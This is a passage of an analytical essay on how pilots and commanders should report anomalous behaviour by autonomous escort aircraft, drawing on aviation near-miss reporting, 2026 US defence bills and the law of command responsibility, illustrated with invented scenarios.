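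The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own rule also covers lower ranks. The Pentagon's 2020 Directive 2311.01 requires personnel to report any incident that credible information suggests may involve a war crime or another violation of the law of war. They normally report through the chain of command, but can also go to the military police or an inspector general. If the escort had shot down an airliner, the pilot would have had to report it even if everyone believed it was an honest mistake, because somebody might have failed to take feasible precautions. A possible violation is much harder to find in a turn that the pilot stopped before the escort attacked anything.

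The Pentagon's accident rules, Instruction 6055.07, broadly define a mishap as an unplanned event that injures people, makes them ill or damages property. The most serious kind, Class A, includes any mishap that kills someone or does at least $2.5 million of damage, under thresholds that took effect in October 2019. The crash of the YFQ-42A in April 2026 was plainly a mishap. The escort's turn does not seem to meet the definition, because it only used a little fuel.

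The Air Force collects reports of some events that do no damage, such as certain flight-control malfunctions, and a conscientious safety officer might file the turn as one of those. But the flight controls may have worked correctly. If the software turned the aircraft because it mistook a contact for a target, the fault was in the targeting, and categories designed for flying hazards fit it poorly.

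A commander can close this reporting gap on one base by adding a sentence to the mission order: "Report any turn the pilot did not order." Only the pilots who receive that order are then required to report such turns.

Reporting matters because one pilot rarely sees enough to recognise a pattern. Suppose an autonomous escort makes an unordered turn on 1% of flights. A pilot who flies 50 sorties has about a 61% chance of never seeing one (0.99⁵⁰), and most of the others will see only one and may think it a fluke. Twenty pilots flying 50 sorties each should see about ten turns in total. Even if they reported only half, an analyst would have about five cases to compare.

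### How aviation collects near misses

Civil aviation had the same problem and changed only after a crash. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. They told their airline, which warned its own pilots, but no warning reached TWA.

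The Federal Aviation Administration set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports. NASA's analysts read each one, may phone its author, and then remove identifying details before putting it in a public database.

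Pilots who report also get limited protection from punishment. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspension, although it may still find that the pilot broke the rule. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, nor does it apply to pilots the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

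The American armed forces add a third protection, for use after serious accidents. The Air Force normally runs two inquiries into a major crash. A safety board tries to prevent the next accident and can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use those witnesses' statements to discipline anyone. A separate accident board collects its own testimony, which can be used in disciplinary and legal proceedings, and publishes its findings. In 1984 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the Air Force did not have to give confidential statements to companies that an injured pilot was suing over an ejection. As a result, injured people and bereaved families may never learn what the most candid witness said.

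For smaller events, aircrew can report hazards voluntarily through the Air Force's Aviation Safety Action Program, which protects their identities. The pilot in the escort example could probably use it. But engineers need the time, place and software version, and only one pilot was directing those two aircraft at that hour, so removing the name would do little to hide who made the report. With a small fleet, protection has to come mainly from a rule about what commanders may do with a report.

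### What the reports catch and what they miss

Protecting people who report their own errors can bring in many more reports. Denmark changed its law in 2001 so that air traffic controllers could report their errors confidentially and without punishment. Naviair, the country's air traffic control provider, received 980 reports in the following year, up from 15 the year before. Most of the increase almost certainly came from controllers reporting errors they would previously have kept to themselves. Many of the new reports were surely trivial, but managers could have learned almost nothing about what was going wrong from the earlier 15.

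For the same reason, the number of reports does not measure how often a machine fails. NASA warns users of its database that reports are voluntary, usually uncorroborated, and cannot show how common a problem is. Reports may increase because a machine has become worse or because its operators have become more honest.

Reports can also leave out important facts. The captain who landed the faulty Boeing 737 MAX safely on the evening before the Lion Air crash filed a report, as the rules required. In the maintenance log, he described the symptoms that seemed to call for a repair, which were that speed and altitude readings disagreed and a warning light had come on. He did not mention that the control column had been shaking, a warning that the aircraft is about to stall, or that the crew had switched off the electric power to the tail. Indonesian investigators found that the omission made the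 fault harder for engineers to diagnose.

Even a complete report is useless unless somebody acts on it. In November 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, an American captain complained through NASA's aviation safety reporting system that the aircraft's manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, happened four months later.

In a worse example, a US Army helicopter collided with an airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. Federal investigators reviewed existing records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 15,214 occasions near the airport when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come within a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.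 The authorities had held evidence of the danger for years before the collision. An incident database for autonomous weapons could fail in the same way if it collects thousands of entries and nobody is responsible for finding the similar ones.

### The proposals of 2026

Two American proposals would require reports of incidents that caused no harm. Senator Kelly's bill would give operators a way to report concerns about a weapon's reliability or its controls "without fear of reprisal". It would also create a central repository of incidents involving autonomous weapons and other military AI.

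Operators must report a broad range of events, including malfunctions that affect the use of force, "unintended or anomalous" behaviour, and failures in the interaction between person and machine that affect control. They must also report cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed".

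That last category seems to fit the escort example, but a unit that wanted to avoid a report could argue that the software had not selected a target and was only preparing a shot to offer the pilot. The category for anomalous behaviour mostly removes that excuse, because it applies regardless of what the software was doing. The escort is also covered even though it is supposed to be semi-autonomous, because the repository includes AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons.

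The bill leaves the defense secretary to decide who must file reports and by when. The secretary must model the repository on aviation safety reporting "to the extent practicable", but the bill does not expressly protect people who report to the repository or keep its contents out of disciplinary cases. Its protection from reprisal applies instead to the operators' channel for raising concerns. Findings would go to the rest of the department where appropriate, and Congress would get a classified briefing at least twice a year.

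The other proposal is in a May 2026 subcommittee draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Its programme would cover all the department's AI, from weapons to office software. Incidents would include events in which AI caused unintended harm, operated outside its approved limits, or seriously reduced performance in realistic conditions. They would also include behaviour that could have caused significant harm "under reasonably foreseeable circumstances".

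The escort's turn probably meets that test if the missile could have launched. If a separate lock had prevented a launch, a commander might argue that no significant harm was foreseeable. Leaving the turn unreported for that reason would be unfortunate, because it could reveal a fault that also affects aircraft without such a lock.

The House draft gives more detail about what happens after a report. A designated official would sort each case by whether it needed a local, programme-wide or department-wide response. Department-wide cases would require a written correction plan, and someone would have to confirm that any fixes in the plan were in place before the system went back into use. These requirements apply only to department-wide cases, so an official who classed the turn as a local matter could leave the rest of the fleet flying with the same software. The draft requires "prompt" reporting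 but sets no deadline for the official to sort the reports.

It also provides for access to logs, system data and information about the model, which matters if the manufacturer holds them. It would protect more people than Kelly's channel, because members of the armed forces, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could all report in good faith without retaliation.

The protection covers only action taken "on the basis of that report alone". If the pilot reports the turn and the aircraft's log then shows that the pilot had ignored two earlier warnings, the commander could cite the log and punish the pilot for ignoring them. Some such limit is necessary, because otherwise people could escape punishment for anything by reporting it first. But a pilot who knows that nobody would open the log without a report may decide not to report. Brown (2026), in *New AI Incident Reporting Program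 Proposed For DOD*, similarly argues that the wording may protect contractors less than they hoped. Brown adds that no federal programme yet monitors AI incidents comprehensively, and that the draft does not make clear who would have to report.

Both ideas made progress in June. Kelly added his provision to the Senate's annual defence bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Armed Services Committee then sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9, and Kelly voted against it despite his amendment, according to Small Wars Journal. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's text would create an incident repository covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Its account does not mention the channel protected from reprisal. The reporting programme was still in the House bill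 when the House committee approved it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

A vote to open debate on the Senate bill failed 50 to 46 on 14 July because it needed 60 votes in favour, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its version eight days later, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee. When the negotiated text came out on 8 December, Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers still disagreed on some points.

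It is unconfirmed whether either reporting scheme or the Senate's human-judgment requirements survived the negotiations. The defense secretary can order the services to report anomalies now, without waiting for Congress.

### Why operators keep quiet

A duty to report anomalies depends on the operator's cooperation, because often nobody else saw what happened. The most obvious reason for an operator to withhold a report is fear of blame. The pilot in the escort example might wonder whether a wrong setting caused the turn, or whether a quicker pilot would have stopped it sooner. Reporting the turn would then invite an inquiry into the pilot's own actions.

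In 2011 and 2012, some American F-22 pilots became dizzy and confused in flight. The Air Force grounded the fleet for more than four months in 2011, then let it fly again without having found the cause. In May 2012 two pilots, Jeremy Gordon and Josh Wilson, explained on television why they had stopped flying the aircraft. They had sought whistleblower protection, and said that other pilots shared their worries but feared that speaking up would hurt their careers. Investigators later traced much of the trouble to a valve in the pilots' pressure vests and other restrictions on their breathing. If pilots hesitated to report a fault that was making them ill, they will probably be even slower to report one that has not yet hurt anyone.

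Some operators don't report an aircraft's odd behavior because they fear it will be grounded. An escort pilot may find the aircraft useful despite its oddness, but expect headquarters to consider only the oddness. This fear is often reasonable. A senior officer who keeps a suspect aircraft flying may lose their career if it kills someone, but is much less likely to be blamed if a fighter is lost because it had no escort.

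Attachment can have a similar effect, even when operators don't intend it. Wood gives the example of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran through gunfire to recover a robot. Operators who have worked with one machine for months may excuse its lapses as they would a friend's. A pilot who says "she's just jumpy near the coast" has noticed a real pattern but is treating it as a personality trait.

The last reason is habit, which may be the most dangerous because nobody has to hide anything. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and its crew of seven in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable to them. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

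Habit can also distort the figures that reach a commander. Suppose a squadron's escorts make ten turns every month that nobody ordered. In January the pilots find this alarming and report eight. In February they report four, and by March they consider the turns normal and report only two. The commander sees a 75% fall and may conclude that the software is becoming more reliable, even though the escorts are still making ten such turns a month.

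### The pilot who hides the turns

Another invented case is harder. Over six months, an escort has shot down two missiles that were about to hit crewed fighters. It has also turned five times towards contacts the pilot had not designated, and each time the pilot ordered it back before it fired. The pilot has left all five turns out of the flight reports, believing that headquarters would ground every escort for a month and that people would die as a result.

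The pilot can use numbers to justify staying silent. Suppose the squadron flies 200 sorties a month, and the escorts save one life in every 100 sorties. Grounding the escorts for a month would lead to two deaths. If the pilot thinks the fault will kill one person in every 1,000 sorties, letting the escorts fly that month would lead to an expected 0.2 deaths. By this estimate, staying silent saves a net 1.8 lives, and the people saved are the pilot's own friends.

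The weak point is the figure of one in 1,000, which the pilot guessed from five turns that ended well. Suppose instead that the fault would bring down an airliner with 150 people aboard once in 10,000 sorties. Over 200 sorties, the expected loss would be 200 ÷ 10,000 × 150 = 3 lives, making it better to ground the escorts. The pilot cannot tell from experience which of these two possibilities is right. Evidence from other squadrons' flights might settle it, but only if their pilots have been reporting what they see.

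Five successful aborts are also weaker evidence than they seem. With the response times in the escort example, the pilot would be too late about 31% of the time if the aircraft was going to fire, so the chance of being in time on all five occasions is 0.69⁵, or about 16%. The pilot may have been skilled or lucky, or the aircraft may never have been going to fire.

The escorts also put the people in the airliner at risk to protect aircrew. The aircrew know about the machines and have accepted the dangers of war, while the people in the airliner have not accepted any risk and get no benefit from the escorts. Even an honest pilot is a poor judge between the two groups when weighing their interests alone and in secret.

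The best defence of the pilot is that a truthful report may lead to a worse decision than silence would, if headquarters really does ground everything at the first report and refuses to listen to argument. Soldiers have sometimes been right to keep information from a superior who was sure to misuse it. But the pilot could report the turns and argue against grounding in the same document, or take the matter to a safety officer outside the squadron. The commander might then allow the escorts to fly far from any airway, or carry only defensive weapons. Hiding the turns keeps anyone from considering those options.

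So the pilot should report, even if the prediction about headquarters is correct. Commanders can make this easier by promising to review each report within a fixed time, say 24 hours, and to treat grounding as only one possible result. They would have to keep that promise even when it was inconvenient.

### Report everything, report some things, or let the aircraft do it

Air forces could require pilots to report every oddity, require reports only above a threshold, or have the aircraft automatically record events and send them directly to analysts. To compare these rules using invented figures, suppose a wing flies 1,000 escort sorties in a month, and eight of them include a serious anomaly. Pilots notice five of the eight, along with 95 harmless oddities. A pilot takes 30 minutes to write a report, and an analyst takes 20 minutes to assess a report or an automatic alert.

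| Rule | When the commander learns | Monthly work | Serious anomalies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report everything | Often days later, once analysts have read the pile | 100 reports, about 83 hours | 5 of 8 |
| Report above a threshold | The same day | 15 reports, about 12 hours | 4 of 8 |
| Automatic recording | Within minutes of landing, or in flight if the link holds | 37 alerts, about 12 hours | 7 of 8 |

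If pilots report everything, they don't have to judge what is serious, which they may do badly. The main weakness of this approach is the 95 harmless reports, because tired pilots will soon start copying out the same two sentences and analysts will skim the reports.

A reporting threshold works well if it names things a pilot can see, as in "Report any unordered turn, any weapon made ready without a designation, any breach of an operating limit and any command the aircraft ignored." "Report significant anomalies" is not usable, because a pilot who has become used to unordered turns will no longer find them significant. In the example, pilots noticed one anomaly that the threshold did not cover, because it fitted none of the categories.

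Automatic recording captures the three incidents that no pilot noticed, and it works even when people are afraid to report. A simple program, separate from the learned software, could send an alert whenever an escort readied a missile without a designation. If the learned software did the flagging, it might record a mistaken turn as a correct response to a hostile contact.

Even a good recorder misses things. It can show that the pilot sent an abort after 11 seconds, but not that the display was confusing for eight of them. It detects only what engineers programmed it to detect, which in the example again leaves out one anomaly. The recording may also be lost if the aircraft goes down at sea. Pilots may resent the recorder as a way of spying on them. Airlines have dealt with this by having a small trusted group, often including a union representative, control access to the names behind the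 flight data. The US Air Force analyses its flight recordings under rules against using them to punish crews. Such protections will be harder to maintain when the recording is also evidence in an inquiry into a death.

The best arrangement combines the three. The aircraft should record the listed events automatically, the pilot should add a short account of each one on the same day, and a voluntary confidential channel should take everything else. In the example, recording would find seven of the serious anomalies, and a pilot who had noticed the eighth could report it through the confidential channel. This adds only modest work if pilots can dictate a few sentences after landing instead of filling in a long form.

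### What the commander does with a report

Suppose the pilot reports the turn 20 minutes after the escorts land. The commander's first job is to preserve the evidence. Somebody should copy the data from both escorts and the fighter before the ground crew restart the aircraft or install an update, since either could overwrite it. The pilot should write down what happened before discussing it with anyone, and separate what they saw from how they interpret it. "It turned left towards an undesignated contact, and the display showed a missile being made ready" is more useful to an engineer than "it tried to attack".

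Until engineers can rule out a launch without a designation, the commander should ground the escorts or send them up unarmed.

Other units need a warning that evening. If the fleet flies 30 sorties a day on the same software, a warning that takes two weeks to go through headquarters arrives after another 420 flights. If the fault occurs on 1% of flights, aircraft will have made about four more unordered turns by then, possibly in busier airspace. The message can be short: "Version 4.2 turned towards an undesignated contact and made a missile ready. Cause unknown. If yours turns without an order, tell both escorts to hold fire." Some warnings will be false alarms, and people will stop paying attention to a commander who sends one every day. Even so, United Airlines' warning about the approach to Dulles would have been worth sending to TWA.

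The report should also go to the service's safety office and the manufacturer, who can compare it with other reports. The safety office should get its copy automatically, because the commander approved the flight and may have reasons to call the turn a minor glitch and not forward the report. If the facts suggest a possible violation of the law of war, the commander must also report it through legal channels, and should keep that inquiry separate from the safety review so that the pilot knows which one the questions are for.

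A report also limits what the commander can later claim not to have known, which has legal consequences if the aircraft flies again and fires. The commander's decision and the reasons for it should be in writing, even if the decision is to do nothing. The pilot should hear back within a day or two, even if engineers are still investigating, because pilots who never hear what became of their reports tend to stop filing them.

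## When a commander is legally responsible for what the machine does

Once the pilot in the escort example has reported the strange turn, the commander can no longer claim to have had no warning. If the aircraft flies again and kills someone, a prosecutor could accuse the commander of failing to control a subordinate, under the doctrine of command responsibility. The prosecutor could also accuse the commander of personally committing a crime by sending up an armed aircraft that might attack civilians. Command responsibility fits machines badly, although debates about autonomous weapons have concentrated on it. The commander's own decision to send up the aircraft is usually easier to judge.

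### The elements of command responsibility

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. The modern doctrine owes much to the trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose troops murdered thousands of civilians in the Philippines in 1944 and 1945. An American military commission sentenced him to death without proof that he had ordered the killings, and in 1946 the US Supreme Court refused to intervene. The case remains controversial, partly because American attacks had cut Yamashita off from many of his troops.

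The prosecution must first show that the superior had effective control over the subordinate, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish the crime. A formal title is neither necessary nor sufficient. In the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice. It acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who coordinated local forces but did not command the camp.

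The superior must also have known about the crime or met a lower standard of knowledge, which differs between treaties. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, that standard is met if superiors "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that a subordinate was committing a breach or was going to. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, goes further and also covers military commanders who, in the circumstances, "should have known".

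Suppose an escort automatically sends an alert about its turn to the commander's inbox, and the commander never opens it. The appeal judges in the Čelebići case held that information only has to be available to a superior, even if the superior never reads it, so the alert would count under the protocol. If the record stays in the aircraft's memory and nobody downloads it, the commander probably has no information in this sense. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor could still argue that a competent commander would have asked for the data.

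The extent of that duty to ask is unsettled. Pre-trial judges discussed it in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops committed murder, rape and pillage in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020), the pre-trial judges read Article 28 as requiring commanders to seek out information, but the trial judges did not rule on the point.

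Finally, the superior must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime, punish it or refer it to the authorities. The trial judges convicted Bemba in 2016, but the appeal judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to how difficult it is to control troops in another country. The Rome Statute also requires the crime to result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control, and the judges in Bemba's case disagreed about how close that connection must be.

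An American commander would probably face a court martial, because the United States has not joined the International Criminal Court. American military law has no separate offence of command responsibility. At the 1971 court martial of Captain Ernest Medina, whose company had massacred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, the judge told the jury to convict only if Medina had actually known what his men were doing. The jury acquitted him. Congress has set a lower standard, "should have known", for enemy commanders tried by military commissions at Guantánamo Bay.

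### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias want to extend the doctrine to autonomous cyber weapons. Their main example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges without any contact with its operators. They argue that such a weapon works within a system of command and control, much as a soldier does, because a commander can give it instructions, restrict its targets, monitor it and withdraw it. Whether this amounts to effective control depends on the design. A commander who receives live reports and can abort an attack has effective control, but a commander whose weapon is inside a closed enemy network may not. If the weapon starts pursuing a goal outside the commander's instructions, the commander no longer has effective control.

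It is harder to show that the machine committed a crime, because a crime normally requires a guilty mind as well as a wrongful act. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a machine could have the necessary knowledge, because it can recognise a target and predict that an attack will destroy it, but they prefer to treat the wrongful act as enough. A soldier with a severe mental illness who kills civilians may have an excuse, but a commander who could have prevented the killing and did nothing is still liable. They think the same should hold for a machine, which has no guilty mind either. The commander cannot imprison the machine, but can "repress" its crimes by repairing it or taking it out of service.

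Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that commanders can restrict, replace and withdraw every weapon they have, and nobody calls the others subordinates. Discipline and promotion, two of the signs of effective control that courts look for, make sense only for people. Effective control also includes the ability to punish subordinates or send them for trial, which a commander cannot do with a machine. Spadaro also rejects the comparison with mental illness, because an excuse covers an exceptional case in which a person who could normally form a criminal intention did not, and a machine can never form one.

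Spadaro's argument is the stronger one under existing law. The UN expert group on these weapons has warned against treating them as if they were people, and the Pentagon's law of war manual states that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, not weapons. Spadaro cites a study in which staff of the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator, but how people perceive a weapon gives a court no reason to treat it as a soldier.

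Ford, a US Army lawyer, takes a middle position in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*. Ford notes that prosecutors need not name the subordinates who committed a crime if they can show that the culprits belonged to a unit under the accused's control. For Ford, this suggests that a subordinate can be a thing. The precedent seems weak, because a unit consists of people who can commit crimes. Ford also accepts that the doctrine of command responsibility would not cover a machine autonomous enough to disobey. Unfortunately, a commander could then escape command responsibility by choosing a weapon that nobody can control.

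The doctrine still applies when a person uses the machine to commit a crime. If an operator deliberately sets a drone to attack a market, and the commander knows and does nothing, the operator is the subordinate and the drone is the weapon. But the commander is liable only if the operator has committed a crime. If the drone attacks the market because of a fault the operator could not have anticipated, the operator has committed no crime, and on Spadaro's view the commander cannot be liable as a superior.

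### The commander's own crime

A court can judge the commander's decision to use the weapon without deciding whether the weapon has anything like a mind. A commander who sends an autonomous drone to kill civilians is guilty in the same way as one who orders artillery to shell them. The dispute is then about what the commander knew or intended.

Suppose a commander activates an autonomous weapon in airspace that airliners use. The commander acts with direct intent if the aim is to hit an airliner. If the aim is something else but the commander is practically certain that the weapon will hit one, the commander acts with knowledge, also called indirect intent. A reckless commander recognises a serious risk to airliners and takes it without adequate justification. A negligent one misses a risk that a careful officer would have noticed.

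Additional Protocol I applies to unlawful attacks on civilians committed "wilfully". Under the Red Cross commentary, this includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence, and the Yugoslavia tribunal took the same view. According to *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), the Rome Statute generally requires "intent and knowledge", which many scholars think excludes recklessness. The reckless commander in the example might therefore be guilty of a war crime under the protocol but not at the International Criminal Court. Ford would also convict for gross negligence, but Bo and colleagues find that neither treaty makes negligence sufficient for these crimes.

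The treaties also differ on whether the attack must cause harm. The protocol requires death or serious injury, while the Rome Statute can cover an attack on civilians that misses. Bo and colleagues expect the protocol's requirement to be difficult to apply to opaque weapons, because investigators may struggle to trace a death to a particular attack.

Most mistaken attacks are not war crimes. A commander can violate the law of war without committing a war crime, as *Duty of commanders*, an entry in an online guide to humanitarian law, points out. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. American investigators found that some of those involved had broken the law of war but had not committed a war crime, because nobody had intended to attack a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties,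 and none faced a court martial.

Regular soldiers also have combatant immunity, which prevents other countries from prosecuting them for killings that comply with the law of war. People without this immunity can be prosecuted for such killings. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for their part in shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine, which killed 298 people. The men may have believed the aircraft was military, but that made no difference because they had no right to shoot down any aircraft.

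### What ignorance excuses

Buchan and Tsagourias reject the defence that a commander did not understand the weapon. They cite an expert manual on cyber warfare, which says that technical complexity does not relieve commanders of their duty to supervise. Commanders also have a duty to learn a weapon's limits, which would mean little if failing to learn them were an excuse.

Knowing that a weapon might do something terrible does not by itself make it reckless to use. Officers know that any weapon can fail, so every order to fire would otherwise be reckless. A prosecutor would therefore go too far by arguing that a commander is always reckless to use a weapon whose software nobody can explain.

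The Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges rejected a similar argument in 2004 in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. They held that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice" for criminal responsibility. Ford applies this sentence to command responsibility, but it comes from the part of the judgment about ordering crimes, where the judges required awareness of a substantial likelihood that a crime would follow. It is therefore, if anything, more relevant to a commander's direct liability for sending a weapon out. Responsibility depends on how much the commander knew about the risk and what the commander did about it.

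**Unforeseeable failure.** Suppose the escorts have flown near airliners for years without trouble, and then one attacks an airliner because a new coating on the airliner's wings confuses the radar. No test or report had suggested this could happen. Bo and colleagues conclude that nobody is criminally responsible for such an event, because intent and knowledge both require foresight.

As with a warning about the strange turn, much depends on how broadly people describe the failure. A sensible test is whether the commander could have acted on the description. Knowing that "software sometimes makes mistakes" would not have helped, but a commander who knew that "this version confuses large aircraft in heavy rain" could have kept the escorts on the ground when it rained.

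After the strange turn, the commander knows that an escort may prepare to fire at a contact the pilot has not designated. Nobody knows whether this will lead to a launch once in 100 flights, once in a million or never, so a prosecutor may be unable to prove that the commander knew of a substantial likelihood of a launch.

American criminal law commonly defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, so a court must also consider the commander's reasons. If engineers could test by noon whether the missile can launch without a designation, a commander who sends the armed escorts on a routine patrol at nine risks killing an airliner's passengers to save three hours. That is hard to justify even if the risk turns out to be small. If enemy bombers are 15 minutes away, the same decision may be reasonable. Ignoring an easy way to learn the failure rate or reduce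 the danger might make a commander reckless, but ignorance of the rate alone does not.

The same reasoning applies to software updates. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that if a commander does not install an available update that would make a weapon better at distinguishing civilian targets, a court could find that the commander should have known the old version was more likely to attack civilians. They also expect commanders who permit automatic updates to restrict which kinds can install themselves.

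**Wilful blindness.** A wilfully blind commander suspects the truth and avoids confirming it, for example by telling the safety officer not to send the escort's flight data until after the next mission. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a person to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The appeal judges in Blaškić's case made a similar distinction for command responsibility, holding that commanders can be liable if they deliberately avoid finding out, but not if they merely neglect to. The Rome Statute's standard for civilian superiors is also close to wilful blindness, because it covers those who "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" a crime.

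A commander who asks for a classified test report and cannot get it is not wilfully blind, but has good reason to set tighter limits on the weapon's use until the report arrives.

### American military offences

In an American court martial, the most likely charge is dereliction of duty, which prosecutors can prove without showing that a war crime occurred or that anyone died. They must show that a service member had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The duty might come from a regulation, an order or the customs of the service.

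Prosecutors would have the strongest case if they could point to a specific duty, such as an order to ground any aircraft that readies a missile without a designation. Directive 3000.09's general requirement of "appropriate care" might also support a charge, but the defence would argue that it does not specify what a commander must do after an unexplained turn.

If someone dies, the charges could include involuntary manslaughter or negligent homicide. Involuntary manslaughter can rest on culpable negligence, which is gross carelessness that disregards the foreseeable consequences for others. Negligent homicide requires only simple negligence. Bo and colleagues note that the American manual for courts martial defines simple negligence as a lack of the care that a reasonably careful person would have shown in similar circumstances. They warn that negligence may be hard to prove with autonomous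 weapons, since a confusing display or automation bias can keep a careful operator from noticing a risk.

### The second mission

Suppose the commander sends the same armed escorts up the next morning, before anyone has established whether a missile could launch without a designation. One escort turns towards a small civilian plane and fires 12 seconds later. The pilot's abort order arrives a second too late, and all four people on the plane die. The commander's legal responsibility depends heavily on whether the pilot had reported the earlier turn.

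| Possible charge against the commander | If the pilot reported the first turn | If the pilot hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility, if a machine can be a subordinate | Strong case | Weak, unless the commander should have found out |
| Command responsibility, if only a person can be a subordinate | None, unless the pilot committed a crime | Weak, even if the pilot committed a crime |
| War crime under the Rome Statute | Very weak | None |
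| War crime under Additional Protocol I | Arguable, if the commander was reckless | None |
| Dereliction of duty | Strong case | Depends on whether the commander skipped a required check |
| Negligent homicide | Arguable | Weak |

If the pilot reported the turn, the commander had a warning. Spadaro, like Miller, thinks a commander can't use surprise as an excuse after a first malfunction. Spadaro adds that, to avoid responsibility from then on, the commander may have to stop using the weapon until engineers have corrected it. The commander in the example did not wait for a correction, or even for a check.

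Even so, a war crimes charge would be difficult. The commander neither wanted to hit a civilian plane nor was practically certain that it would happen, so the Rome Statute probably does not apply. Under Additional Protocol I, a prosecutor could argue recklessness, but would also have to show that the commander launched an attack, when the order was for an escort flight and nobody had chosen a target. An American prosecutor would do better to charge dereliction of duty and negligent homicide, because those offences concern the commander's carelessness, not intent to attack civilians.

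The commander would have a good defence if engineers had confirmed in writing that a separate lock made an undesignated launch impossible, and the lock then failed. Commanders must be able to rely on specialists they have no reason to doubt. Urgency could also help, but only if the escorts were needed that morning and could not do the job unarmed.

The pilot's report would still be a warning after a change of command. International courts have generally refused to hold new commanders responsible for failing to punish crimes committed before they took over. But a new commander who arrived overnight, read the report and sent the escorts up anyway would have made the decision to fly.

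The pilot who reported the turn has done most of what the law could require. Under American military law, obeying an order is a defence unless the person knew the order was unlawful or anyone of ordinary sense would have known. The Rome Statute has a similar rule but also requires that the person was legally obliged to obey. An order to fly an escort mission does not look unlawful, even with a suspect aircraft. The defence would not cover carelessness during the flight, such as ignoring the display for ten seconds.

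The pilot would be in more trouble if they recognised the plane as civilian, had time to abort the attack and did nothing. Because the aircraft started the attack, the pilot's only fault would be failing to act, and it is unclear whether this counts as committing a war crime. Bo and colleagues explain that the states negotiating the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. Additional Protocol I does require states to act against grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so. An American court martial could at least convict such a pilot of dereliction of duty.

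If the pilot hid the first turn, much of the legal risk shifts from the commander to the pilot. The pilot knew about the danger, kept it from the only person who could ground the aircraft, and flew again. The order to fly would be a poor defence, because the pilot withheld the reason not to give it. Besides dereliction and negligent homicide, the pilot could face a charge of making a false official statement if they signed a report they knew was false, with intent to deceive.

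The commander might still be at fault for ignoring other sources of information. If the aircraft sent automatic alerts that the commander left unread, the commander had the information that Additional Protocol I requires. If the base checked flight data after every sortie and the commander cancelled the checks to save time, a prosecutor could argue that the commander should have known. Otherwise the commander has a strong defence. Once the facts are known, though, the commander must refer the pilot's conduct to investigators.

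This gives commanders an incentive to avoid reports from their pilots, because a commander who receives none is legally responsible for less. The rules on wilful blindness cover commanders who discourage reports, but it is hard to prove that they did so deliberately. The Rome Statute's "should have known" test weakens the incentive more, because commanders can be held responsible under it for not asking.

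### When authorisation and attack are months apart

All these tests become harder to apply as more time passes between the decision to use a weapon and the attack. Ford compares two cases. In one, an operator activates a missile system that destroys an obviously civilian aircraft ten seconds later, and the operator has plainly caused the deaths. In the other, someone activates an autonomous weapon in January and it shoots down a civilian aircraft in April. Whether that person caused the deaths depends on how well the software could distinguish civilian aircraft, whether anyone had tested it in those conditions, and what the commander knew about its limits.

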